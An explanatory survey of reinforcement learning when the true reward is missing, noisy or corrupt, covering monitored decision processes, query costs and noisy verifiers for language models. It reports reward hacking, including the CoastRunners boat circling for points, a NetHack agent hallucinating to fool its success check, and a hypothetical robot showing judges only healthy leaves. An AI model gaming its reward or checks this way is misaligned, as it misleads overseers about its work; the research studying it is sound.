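# Reinforcement learning when the true reward is hidden or unreliable

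## The reward an agent receives and the reward its designers mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. The method has produced agents that beat champions at Go and poker, and companies now use it to train most large language models. Nobody has to show the agent the right action, but the reward is its only evidence of what counts as doing well.

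In a textbook problem, the reward is correct by definition. In practice, somebody has to produce it with a sensor, code, a paid rater or another model, and it can be missing, noisy or wrong. Researchers have responded in two main ways. Some try to learn the correct reward from other evidence, such as people's comparisons between two attempts. Others change the objective so that the agent does tolerably well even when the reward is wrong.

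### The standard setting

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the idea with a thermostat. The state is the room's current temperature, say 65°F, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, usually by giving each action a probability. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings. After many rounds, the agent settles on something like "on below 70, off otherwise". Physics determines how fast the room warms, which the agent can exploit but not change.

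The formal version is a Markov decision process, which Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, write as a tuple ⟨S, A, R, P, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. R is the reward function, which yields a reward for taking a given action in a given state. P is the transition function: given the present state and action, it fixes the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that the present state already contains everything in the past that bears on what happens next. The agent starts out knowing neither R nor P. Its aim is a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards:

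G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 1 if it arrives now, 0.9 if it arrives a step later, and about 0.35 if it arrives ten steps later. If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the discounted sum of rewards stays finite even if the task never ends.

A household robot is a better running example than a thermostat because more can go wrong with it. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) simulates a robot that waters plants. It moves around a ten-by-ten grid with eight plants, and at each step it can move, stay put or water. The reward is +1 for watering a dry or partly dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one, and −0.2 for pouring water on the floor. Every plant starts fully dry and needs two waterings, plants occasionally dry out again, and an episode lasts 100 steps.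 With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a robot that walks for two steps and then waters a dry plant twice has a return of 0.81 + 0.73, or 1.54, over those four steps. If it spills water on the floor before doing the same, its return is 1.19, because the spill subtracts 0.2 and the positive rewards arrive a step later.

### How a language model learns from a score

Language models train on the same principle, in a simplified form that Lambert describes. The state is the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) gives it a single score. In the basic setup, the answer does not determine the next prompt, so there is no next state to plan for and no need to discount later rewards. A model that works through a long task with tools is closer to the watering robot, because it takes many actions before it is scored.

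The usual learning method is policy gradient. The model writes several answers to one prompt, the grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to the gap. If four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, so their updates are weighted by 0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. Each answer y to a prompt x contributes (r − b)∇log π(y|x) to the update, where r is its score, b is the average, and the gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable. Subtracting b makes the updates much less noisy and does not change their expected value as long as b does not depend on the answer being scored. For this reason, some versions average only the *other* answers' scores.

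The score r is the only term in that expression that represents an answer's quality. If a grader overrates long answers, training makes them more likely in the same way it would make correct answers more likely. Many training runs limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving far from the starting model (the reference policy), though Lambert observes that many recipes for training reasoning models now drop the penalty.

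### True reward, observed reward and regret

The true reward is the score that expresses what the designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The observed reward is the number the agent receives in training, if it receives one. Parisi and colleagues give the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. Nobody is there to complain, but the floor is still wet. They add that the robot should not treat silence as a sign that all behaviour is equally good, nor learn to avoid the owner or damage the sensors to escape negative feedback.

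Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable performance under the true reward. If J(π) is the expected true return of a policy π, and J* is the highest expected true return any policy could achieve, then the regret of π is J* − J(π). Because this definition doesn't include the observed reward, an agent can maximize the observed reward and still have enormous regret. The agent generally can't calculate its own regret, because that requires knowing the true reward.

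The true reward is an idealisation. It fits plant care, where nearly everyone agrees what a healthy fern looks like, better than it fits essays or advice, where two careful readers may want different things and neither may have settled views. The concept is still useful because without it we could not say that an observed reward is wrong.

The most common reason for not giving an agent the true reward is probably that measuring it takes too much money or time. For an agent that waters plants, Mohammedalamen and Bowling point out that a moisture sensor in every pot may cost too much, and that no owner has time to comment on every watering.

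Sometimes the true reward is easy to check but comes too late or too rarely to learn from. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that researchers use to test agents. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning gets no usable signal, so researchers commonly train on the game's running score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters and made no progress towards winning.

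Other goals depend on judgement. No instrument measures whether a reply is suitably polite, and a rater's score records one person's opinion at one moment. Still other goals never get written down, often because they are too obvious for anyone to think of. An owner who lists the robot's duties will mention the ferns and the cactus but won't think to mention the television.

In all these cases designers fall back on a proxy reward, meaning any reward function that stands in for the true one during training.

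### Four faults in a watering robot's reward

Suppose the robot's owner travels often and the pots have no sensors. While she is away, the robot gets *no signal*. The plants still live or die, so the true reward still exists, but the robot cannot see it. Parisi and colleagues model this by adding a monitor, a second process that determines whether the agent sees the reward at each step. Recording a zero whenever no reward arrives would give drowning a wet fern the same reward as rescuing a dry one.

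Now let her install cheap moisture probes, each of which mistakes dry for wet, or wet for dry, one time in five at random. This is a *noisy* reward. Watering a dry plant pays 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 on average, and watering a wet one pays −0.6. The gap has shrunk from 2 to 1.2, so the robot needs more trials to see it, but watering dry plants still comes out ahead and watering wet ones still loses. Patience cures this particular fault. (Not every random error is so well behaved.)

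If the probe in the pot by the radiator has broken and *always* reads dry, more training only strengthens the robot's preference for that pot. Theorists call this a decision process with a corrupt reward, here one that is consistently wrong in one place. Ignoring discounting, a robot that waters that pot for all 100 steps collects an observed reward of 100. Its true reward is about −96, from +2 for the first two waterings and −98 for the rest, with a difference of a point or two if the soil dries out along the way. Watering all eight plants twice would have earned a true reward of 16, so the robot's regret is over 110. But its observed reward would have been far lower, because the other pots probably couldn't have yielded much more than 20, even if some plants dried out again.

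The last fault can occur without any broken equipment. The owner comes home, throws out the probes, and rates each plant from the doorway, where she can see only its front. She rates what she sees accurately, but gives the same mark to a plant that is green all round and one that is green in front and withered behind. A robot that learns to turn the good side towards the door therefore scores as well as one that learns to keep plants alive. A *judge who sees only part* of the outcome differs from a broken probe because the robot can influence what she sees at every pot in the house. She could tell the two robots apart by walking round the plants, but not by rating them more often from the same doorway.

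The type of fault matters because repeated readings average out the random errors of a cheap probe but reinforce the consistent error of a broken one. Real systems usually have several faults at once, which makes them harder to diagnose than the probes in the house with eight plants.

### CoastRunners

The best-known real case is an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Most players take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. The team assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games with the score as the reward.

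The agent found a secluded lagoon where three targets reappeared soon after a boat knocked them down. Instead of racing, it steered in a wide circle there, timed so that it hit each target just as it reappeared. It also caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way along the course. It scored about 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally.

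Nothing was missing or noisy in this reward, and as a count of targets it was perfectly accurate. It failed as a measure of racing, and it failed in one spot, much as the probe by the radiator did. DeepMind (2020) describes the target points as a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps meant to make the real goal easier to learn, and observes that such rewards can change which policy is optimal unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based bonus pays for the *change* in some fixed measure of the state, such as the distance left to the finish. Discounting aside, a boat would gain points by sailing forwards and lose them again by sailing back, so a full circle would earn nothing. Targets that reappear pay out on every lap. (In OpenAI's account the points came with the game, so this was a scheme the team adopted and not one it designed.)

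Dharna and colleagues draw a different lesson, that one cannot judge a reward function apart from its environment. If the targets had been laid out slightly differently, or there had been no lagoon, the boat would probably not have learned to circle. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. If so, a proxy can pass every check on one course and fail on another.

The boat is a case of reward hacking, which requires both high observed reward and poor performance by the true reward. Dharna and colleagues use a slightly looser description that counts any effective but unintended way of getting reward, but an unexpected method is not a fault in itself. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move so odd that some watching players thought its operator had made a mistake, yet it won the game, as its designers wanted. Reward hacking does not imply mischief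 either. Only the score distinguished racing from circling in the boat's training, and circling scored higher. Formal definitions of hackability go further by comparing how the proxy and the true reward rank whole sets of policies.

The problem persists a decade later. *AI Finds A Way* collects 26 episodes of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, including another from NetHack. In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues used a language model to identify what looks like progress in the game, built a learned reward from this, and trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. The task's success check credited the agent with finding her 40 percent of the time, where earlier methods had often failed to reach her at all. But the researchers found that the agent stayed on the first level and hunted for a yellow mold,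 which it killed and ate. Eating the mold makes the player's character hallucinate, and during a hallucination every monster on the screen changes its appearance at random from step to step. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the check recorded a success because it only tested whether an Oracle symbol stood beside the agent.

The episodes in the collection were chosen because they are surprising, so they cannot show how often training goes wrong in this way. The mold case does bear on the hope that the problem will fade as agents get better and absorb more human knowledge. Earlier algorithms attempted the task with the same flawed check, and none of them uncovered the flaw. The experimenters guess that the language model's guidance helped their agent explore well enough to run into the game's rarer rules.

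## Rewards the agent sometimes or never sees

The NetHack agent received a reward at every step, though it was sometimes wrong, whereas the watering robot receives no reward while its owner is away. Missing rewards are the simplest of these faults to study because only the delivery of the reward fails.

### The monitor as a second process

Parisi and colleagues describe the situation with two decision processes that run side by side. One is the environment, with the usual states, actions, transitions and rewards. The other is the monitor, which has its own. A monitor state might be "owner at home" or the charge left in a sensor's battery, and a monitor action might be a request for feedback. At each step the agent sees both states and picks a pair of actions, one for each process. Written out, a monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP) is the tuple

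⟨Sᵉ, Aᵉ, Pᵉ, Rᵉ, M, Sᵐ, Aᵐ, Pᵐ, Rᵐ, γ⟩

where e marks the environment and m the monitor. The new ingredient is M, the monitor function. It takes the environment reward rᵉ and the monitor's state and action, and returns either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "no reward observed". The monitor's next state can depend on what happens in the environment, since the robot may have to walk to a sensor or press a button. Seeing a reward can therefore take several steps of planning.

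The agent's goal is to maximize the expected discounted sum of the environment reward rᵉ and the monitor reward rᵐ. The environment reward counts at every step, even when the agent doesn't see it. The agent always sees the monitor reward, which is usually negative, such as −0.2 for bothering the owner, though the definition doesn't require it to be.

The environment reward does not depend on the monitor, so a spill lowers it even when no one is watching. Treating the owner's complaint as a delayed reward in an ordinary decision process would not always have the same effect. The floor may dry before she comes home, as Parisi and colleagues point out, and then the agent would receive no penalty for the spill.

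Nearly all the results below assume a *truthful* monitor, which shows either the exact reward or ⊥. A monitor that shows wrong numbers raises the separate problem of corrupt rewards.

### Why zeros and deletions fail

When some rewards are missing, a programmer using an ordinary learning algorithm will probably think of either setting them to zero or dropping those steps from the training data.

Parisi and colleagues use an example with three places, A, B and C, to show the problem with treating unseen rewards as zero. A round trip between A and B earns −10 on one leg and +2 on the other. A round trip between B and C earns −1 and +1. The agent can ask to see any reward without penalty. If it gives future rewards enough weight, the best policy is to go back and forth between B and C, for a total of 0 per round trip. An agent that records a zero for every missing reward instead goes back and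 forth between A and B, asking to see the reward only on the +2 leg. It records a total of +2 per round trip, although the true total is −8.

They then tested both repairs on three-by-three grids with a goal worth 1. Two of the grids also had cells with a penalty of 10, and monitoring carried a penalty of 0.2 a step. They used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. When missing rewards were replaced with zeros, the agent crossed the penalty cells unmonitored and requested monitoring only where it could collect a positive reward. Other fill-in values also did badly. When steps with unseen rewards were dropped, the agent requested monitoring at every step because it never updated its estimates for unmonitored actions. One grid had a button that switched monitoring on and off, and the same agent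 moved at random there whenever monitoring was off. Each variant reached the same policy in all 100 of its repetitions.

A third approach found the best policy on every grid. The agent keeps a table of the average reward it has observed for each environment state and action, and uses that average whenever the monitor shows ⊥. The averages don't depend on the monitor's state, so they still apply when the reward is hidden. This agent took up to twice as long as one that saw every reward, and the gap was largest when the rewards were noisy. Parisi and colleagues prove that the method converges to an optimal policy if the agent can keep returning to every combination of states, if every environment reward is visible under some monitor state or action, and if the monitor is truthful.

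### Solvable, unsolvable and hopeless cases

Real homes will often fail to meet the requirement that every reward be observable somewhere. To work out what an agent can still learn, Parisi and colleagues call two Mon-MDPs *indistinguishable* if they have the same states, actions, transitions and monitor rewards, and if every policy produces each possible record of observations with the same probability in both. With a truthful monitor, indistinguishable Mon-MDPs can differ only in rewards that the agent never sees.

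A Mon-MDP is *solvable* if at least one policy is optimal in every problem indistinguishable from it, and *unsolvable* otherwise. It is *hopeless* if it is indistinguishable from every problem with the same states, actions, transitions and monitor rewards. For example, a Mon-MDP is hopeless if its monitor always shows ⊥, because the agent can learn the transitions and monitor rewards but nothing about the task's rewards.

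Suppose a small grid has a visible reward of +1 at the goal and one cell whose reward the agent never sees. If the hidden reward is +1, the best route crosses that cell, and if it is −1, the best route goes around it. No policy is optimal in both cases, so the problem is unsolvable. It isn't hopeless, though, because standing still is a mistake in both cases. A problem with a hidden reward is still solvable if the agent collects that reward on the first step of every episode whatever it does, because the reward then adds the same amount to every policy's return.

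For unsolvable cases that are not hopeless, Parisi and colleagues suggest preparing for the worst:

π* = arg max_π min_{m′} E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹(rᵉ + rᵐ) | π, m′]

The minimum is over all problems m′ indistinguishable from the real one. In practice, this means giving every reward that can never be seen its lowest possible value, then finding the best policy. On the small grid, the agent goes around the hidden cell and collects the +1.

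### What a look is worth

Even in a solvable problem, the agent has to decide when to observe the reward, and observing it usually carries a penalty. Researchers first studied this decision in bandits, problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses between the same actions ("arms") and the state never changes. The theory of *partial monitoring* covers bandits whose feedback reveals the payoff only in part. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies the special case in which the agent sees a reward only if it accepts a fixed penalty c, called the query cost.

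Partial monitoring classifies problems by how fast the worst-case regret grows with the number of rounds n. The regret doesn't grow in trivial problems, and it grows as n^(1/2) in easy ones, n^(2/3) in hard ones and n in hopeless ones. An ordinary bandit is easy, but a bandit with a query cost is hard. Suppose two arms differ by Δ in average payoff, so that telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each try of the worse arm adds Δ to the regret, so telling the arms apart adds about 1/Δ in total, while staying with the worse arm throughout adds nΔ. The worst case is the gap at which these two amounts are equal, Δ ≈ 1/√n, which gives a regret of about √n. With a query cost c, each observation adds c however small the gap is, so telling the arms apart adds about c/Δ². This equals nΔ at Δ ≈ (c/n)^(1/3), which gives a regret of about c^(1/3)n^(2/3). Over a million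 rounds with c = 1, ignoring constants, the regret is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

The standard way of exploring also doesn't work when there is a query cost. Many efficient algorithms are *optimistic*, meaning they overestimate the value of actions they have rarely tried, so the agent tries them and the estimates fall to realistic values. But taking an action and querying its reward always appears worse, by exactly the query cost c, than taking the same action without querying, so an optimistic agent never queries.

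*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example of an agent that starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the far right. The agent sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which gives a negative reward. It initially rates both coins equally high, so it walks to the nearer one, collects it, sees no reward, and has no reason to lower its estimate. It repeats this forever. To learn that the large coin is worth more, it would have to press the button, which it rates as a pure loss.

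Krueger and colleagues show that in a bandit where observing a reward has a cost, the best plan is to query rewards for a while and then stop for good. If a query isn't worth its cost now, it won't be worth it a round later, when the agent has the same information and less time to use it. The stopping point is hard to find because a single query rarely changes which arm seems best, so an agent that values queries one at a time stops too early. Their rule of thumb estimates how many queries in a row it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the best. The agent queries only if the total cost of those queries is below a set multiple of the regret it expects from committing now. In simulations, this rule never quite beat the alternatives, but it held up better when the query cost changed.

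In problems with many states, some rewards are never worth observing. Every game of chess starts from the same board, so knowing the value of that board cannot improve play. Krueger and colleagues tested this on a path that forks only at its far end. Methods that estimated the value of each query did better there because they did not query rewards in states the agent could not avoid. On a plain chain of states, the same methods queried too much and did worse. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) relates the problem to Bayes-adaptive decision processes, in which the agent's current beliefs are part of the state and querying a reward is one more action to plan.

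All of this work assumes that a request always succeeds and always carries the same penalty. But a monitor may fail to respond to nineteen requests in twenty, or respond only after the robot has crossed the room, and it may never show some rewards.

### Monitored MBIE-EB

Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, designed an algorithm for such monitors. It extends an older method, MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus). An agent using MBIE-EB estimates transitions and rewards from experience. It then adds a bonus of β/√N to each estimated reward, where N is the number of times it has tried that action in that state, and computes the best policy for the resulting model. The bonus shrinks as N grows, so the agent tries actions it has rarely tried early on and relies more on evidence later.

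The monitored version begins by giving each unknown quantity its own bonus. The reward it plans with is

R̄ᵉ + βᵉ/√N(sᵉ,aᵉ) + R̄ᵐ + βᵐ/√N(sᵐ,aᵐ) + β/√N(s,a)

Here R̄ᵉ and R̄ᵐ are the average environment and monitor rewards so far, and the last bonus covers the transitions. The count N(sᵉ,aᵉ) goes up only when the agent sees the environment reward. If a reward can never be seen, its bonus never shrinks, and the agent keeps going back to try to observe it.

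To stop this, the algorithm replaces the estimate and bonus for any environment reward it has never seen with the lowest value that reward could have. This is too pessimistic at the start of training, when the agent has seen almost nothing, because it would avoid rewards that one more visit might reveal.

The remedy is to set some episodes aside for observation. In these episodes the agent ignores the task and plans with an artificial reward for trying actions whose environment reward it has never seen. The artificial reward is an upper estimate of the chance that another try will reveal the environment reward after N failures. It equals 1 − exp(−β′/N), where the constant β′ sets how confident the agent must be before giving up. With β′ = 3, the estimate is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred. The agent also gets a smaller bonus for rarely tried actions. In the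 experiments, the number of observation episodes grew only logarithmically with the total, so nearly all episodes went to the task.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first finite-time guarantee for Mon-MDPs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the best worst-case value at all but about

|S||A|H / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ)

time steps, leaving out logarithmic factors. |S| and |A| are the numbers of joint states and actions, H is the length of the longest episode, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability with which the agent observes an environment reward. The 1/ρ is there because a reward that shows up with probability ρ takes 1/ρ tries, on average, for each reading. At ρ = 0.05 that is twenty tries. For a simpler bandit version, the paper has a matching lower bound, so no cleverer algorithm could remove this factor. Rewards that never appear do not affect ρ at all,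 since the algorithm settles for the worst-case value there.

The bound can't be used to predict training time. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound 100,000 times larger, and Kazemipour and colleagues tuned the algorithm's constants by hand for each environment.

Their main test, Bottleneck, is a grid with gold bars worth 0.1, a treasure chest worth 1 and a snake worth -10. The agent never sees the rewards in some cells. A button switches on the monitor, which reduces the reward by 0.2 per step. They compared against the exploration method that Parisi and colleagues proposed in *Beyond Optimism*. That method finds the action the agent has tried least. If that action's count has fallen too far behind the logarithm of elapsed time, the agent goes to try it. Otherwise, the agent follows its current estimates. The method doesn't need optimism, and it converges when every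 reward is observable.

In Bottleneck, the older method kept walking into the hidden cells because it started with random guesses about them and nothing corrected those guesses. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid those cells and go to the chest, even when the monitor, once switched on, revealed a reward only 5 percent of the time, though learning then took much longer. Giving the algorithm a correct model of that monitor in advance cut the number of steps by 30 percent on average. Across 48 benchmark problems, Monitored MBIE-EB beat the older method in 43 and matched it in five.

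The hidden cells in Bottleneck gave a reward of −10, the lowest in the task, so the worst-case assumption happened to be right. If they had given a high reward, the same agent would still have avoided them. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge this. They also concede in a footnote that the older method would eventually learn to avoid such cells if it started with pessimistic guesses, so part of its failure comes from how they initialised it. The 48 benchmarks are better evidence that the new algorithm explores well, but they are all small because the algorithm needs a separate count for every state and action.

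### Plants that nobody checks

The watering room from the previous section has about 4.4 × 10²¹ states, far too many for a table. Mohammedalamen and Bowling therefore replace the table of average rewards with a neural network. The network learns from the steps on which the robot saw a reward, and predicts the reward on every step. A second network learns to estimate returns from those predictions. Unlike a table, a network also makes predictions for situations with no observed rewards, and the four experiments test when those predictions are good.

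In the first, the robot could ask to be monitored on any step for a penalty of 0.2. The robot with a reward model soon stopped asking and came close to the best achievable return. The two simple repairs again fell short. The robot that filled in missing rewards with zeros asked constantly, and the one that dropped steps with unseen rewards asked whenever it watered. Oddly, this is the reverse of the result on the three-by-three grids, where the zero-filling agent was the one that asked selectively.

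Mohammedalamen and Bowling next took the choice away and monitored only the left half of the room. This problem is unsolvable by the formal definition, because the robot cannot distinguish a world in which plants on the right need water from one in which watering harms them. The robot still watered properly on both sides and earned about the same reward on each. To measure the transfer, they divide the reward model's average squared error on unobserved steps by its error on observed ones. The ratio was 1.004, so the model was almost as accurate in the unmonitored half as in the monitored one.

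This doesn't contradict the theory. The network relied on an added assumption, that things that look alike should be treated the same way, and this was true in this room. The worst-case rule doesn't assume this, so a robot following it would assign the minimum reward to every step in the right half of the room, avoid that half as much as it could, and let the plants there dry out. It would lose about half the achievable reward.

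The third experiment shows how the network's assumption can fail. Mohammedalamen and Bowling put four cacti in the unmonitored half, along with four ordinary plants. Watering a cactus gives a reward of −1, but the robot never observed that reward. The network received plant types as three binary channels, with 110 for an ordinary plant and 011 for a cactus. Despite the different inputs, the robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants. The error ratio exceeded two billion, mainly because the model fitted the monitored half so precisely. Predicting +1 when the true reward is −1 gives a squared error of only 4. The model still failed completely on the cacti, and nothing in the robot's observed rewards would have revealed the failure.

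For the last experiment, they made the policy more cautious where it had less evidence about rewards. They trained 500 reward models on the same observed steps, each from a different random start. The models' predictions are similar where the robot has seen many rewards but can differ where it has seen none. They then trained the policy with a method called *k-of-N*. At each iteration, the program draws N models at random, evaluates the current policy under each, and improves the policy against the average of the k models under which it does worst. Setting k = N gives ordinary averaging, while a small k with a large N approximates the average over the worst tail of outcomes, which financial economists call conditional value at risk.

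Suppose ten models predict the reward for watering an unknown kind of plant. Six predict +1 and four predict −1. The average is 0.2, so watering looks better than doing nothing. But the five worst predictions average −0.6 and the single worst is −1, so the robot leaves the plant alone under 5-of-10 or 1-of-10. For a familiar dry plant, all ten models predict something near +1, and the robot waters it under any of these settings.

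The test room had ordinary plants and cacti in both halves. The unmonitored half also had four plants of kinds the robot had never seen, with channel codes that matched neither ordinary plants nor cacti. The table shows waterings per episode for the robot with a single reward model, and the change under each cautious policy.

| Plant | Single reward model | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | × 1.30 | × 1.29 |
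| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | × 1.17 | × 1.16 |
| Unknown, code 100 | 4.01 | × 0.20 | × 0.19 |
| Unknown, code 111 | 0.10 | × 0.56 | × 0.41 |
| Unknown, code 010 | 0.01 | × 0.27 | × 0.25 |

No policy ever watered the two remaining kinds, 001 and 101. Code 100 is the exact opposite of the code for a cactus, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect that the network treated it as a "super-plant". With caution, the agent watered it a fifth as often. The figure of 4.01 is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.81 to 8.02 over 30 runs.

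The cautious robots also watered ordinary plants more than the other robot did. Mohammedalamen and Bowling attribute this to the ensemble, which tends to be more accurate than one model. That accuracy could also explain some of the drop in watering unknown plants. A 10-of-10 policy, which averages the models without any pessimism, would separate this effect from that of caution, but the table doesn't include one. Leaving the unknown plants dry may also have been wrong, because any that needed water would have died.

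### Learning from reactions alone

In a hopeless Mon-MDP, the agent never sees a reward, but it may still see other reactions, such as its owner's frown. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) study when an agent can learn from such reactions without being told which ones are good. Their example is a prosthetic arm that reads its user's brain signals after each movement. The signals reflect whether the user wanted that movement, but nobody has labelled them.

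In each round, the learner sees a context x, picks one of K actions, and receives a feedback vector y, such as a brain recording. The reward r, which is either 0 or 1, is hidden. One round does not affect the next, so the learner does not need to plan ahead. The learner fits a policy π together with a decoder ψ, which maps y to a guess at r between 0 and 1.

Simply maximising the decoded reward fails, because a decoder that outputs 1 for everything gets a perfect score. Xie and colleagues instead maximise the *difference* between the policy's decoded reward and that of a policy known to be bad, such as choosing at random. If the feedback depends only on the hidden reward, this difference equals

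(V(π) − V(π_bad)) × Δψ

V is the true expected reward. Δψ is the decoder's average output after a success minus its average output after a failure. The constant decoder has Δψ = 0 and gains nothing. Any decoder with a positive Δψ, even a poor one, ranks the policies in the right order, but the learner needs more data to detect that order when Δψ is small.

Two negative factors also make a positive product, so a decoder that reads every frown as a smile can earn a positive score when paired with the worst policy. If one of ten actions is right, random choice succeeds a tenth of the time. The best policy with a perfect decoder then scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, while the worst policy with a reversed decoder scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the learner picks the correct pair. With only two actions, both pairs score 0.5, and the learner cannot tell from the data which reaction means yes.

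Random actions must therefore fail often, and the feedback must carry some information about the reward. Xie and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold and the feedback depends only on the reward, an algorithm that alternates random trials with its current best policy has regret that grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds, the same power as for an agent charged for each reward it observes. The algorithm must start with purely random actions so that it doesn't confuse high reward with low. For ten actions and a perfect decoder, their formula puts the length of this random phase at a little over 300 rounds.

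The assumption that feedback depends only on the reward is the hardest to meet in practice. Suppose the owner smiles whenever the robot goes near the ferns, whether or not the plants are healthy. The smile then depends on the action as well as the result, and a robot that learned to seek smiles could spend all day at the ferns. Two later papers loosen the assumption. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets the feedback depend on the action too, as long as the context has no further influence. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) lets it depend on the context, such as which user of a recommender system is reacting, since two equally pleased people may click differently. Its method builds a reward estimate that never overrates a policy and is nearly accurate for the best one, so a policy cannot rank first merely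 because its users react warmly to everything.

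## Rewards with random errors, and which errors matter

A language model in training usually receives a score for each answer, often from a verifier that compares the answer with a known solution or runs it against unit tests. Verifiers sometimes reject correct answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of these errors, reports measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2 percent of the correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of the wrong ones.

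### What random errors do to the average reward

Suppose a verifier scores answers 1 or 0, passes a wrong answer with probability a, and fails a right answer with probability b. If the true reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a right answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. One expression covers both cases:

E[observed reward] = a + (1 − a − b) × r

Right answers score higher on average than wrong ones as long as a + b is below 1. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, right answers average 0.8 and wrong answers average 0.1. The constant a is mostly harmless in language-model training, because the usual methods subtract the average score of a group of answers. The factor that matters is 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index. It was 0.6 for the cheap moisture probes, where a = b = 0.2. At a + b = 1, the score carries no information about correctness, and above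 1, wrong answers score higher on average.

This guarantee covers only true rewards with two levels. Suppose a grader marks answers 0 (poor), 1 (middling) or 2 (excellent). It always marks poor and middling answers correctly, but gives excellent answers a 0 six times in ten. Excellent answers then average 0.8, which is lower than the 1 that middling answers receive.

### Undoing the errors

If the designers know both error rates, they can replace each score with a corrected one:

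corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a pass becomes 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a fail becomes −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. A right answer passes 80 percent of the time, so its corrected score averages 0.8 × 1.29 + 0.2 × (−0.14) = 1. A wrong answer passes 10 percent of the time, so its corrected score averages 0.1 × 1.29 + 0.9 × (−0.14) = 0. These averages equal the true rewards, even though each single score is still wrong.

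Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted this correction from earlier work on classifiers trained with mislabelled data. Their version handles any number of reward levels, using a confusion matrix C whose entry in row j, column k is the probability that the agent observes level k when the true level is j. If R lists the true levels, the corrected scores are C⁻¹R. For the grader above, these are 0, 1 and 5, and an excellent answer, which gets the top mark four times in ten, averages 2 again.

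Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with corrected rewards still converges to the best policy. But the correction makes the rewards more variable, and their bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/det(C)². With two reward levels, det(C) is 1 − a − b, so the factor is about 2 when a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, and 100 when a = 0.4 and b = 0.5.

The agent rarely knows the error rates in advance. Wang and colleagues estimate them by pooling repeated readings of the reward for the same state and action, guessing the true reward from the pool, and counting how often the readings differ from that guess. This requires the true reward to be the same each time that action is taken in that state. They report that a standard policy-gradient agent improved its average score on five Atari games by 84.6 percent when the error rate was 10 percent, and by 80.8 percent when it was 30 percent.

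The simple correction has no effect in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the most common algorithm for training reasoning models. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, as in the policy-gradient method described earlier, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers pass, GRPO weights them by +1 and the other two by −1, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 1.29 and −0.14. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates what the standard deviation would have been without errors and divides by that.

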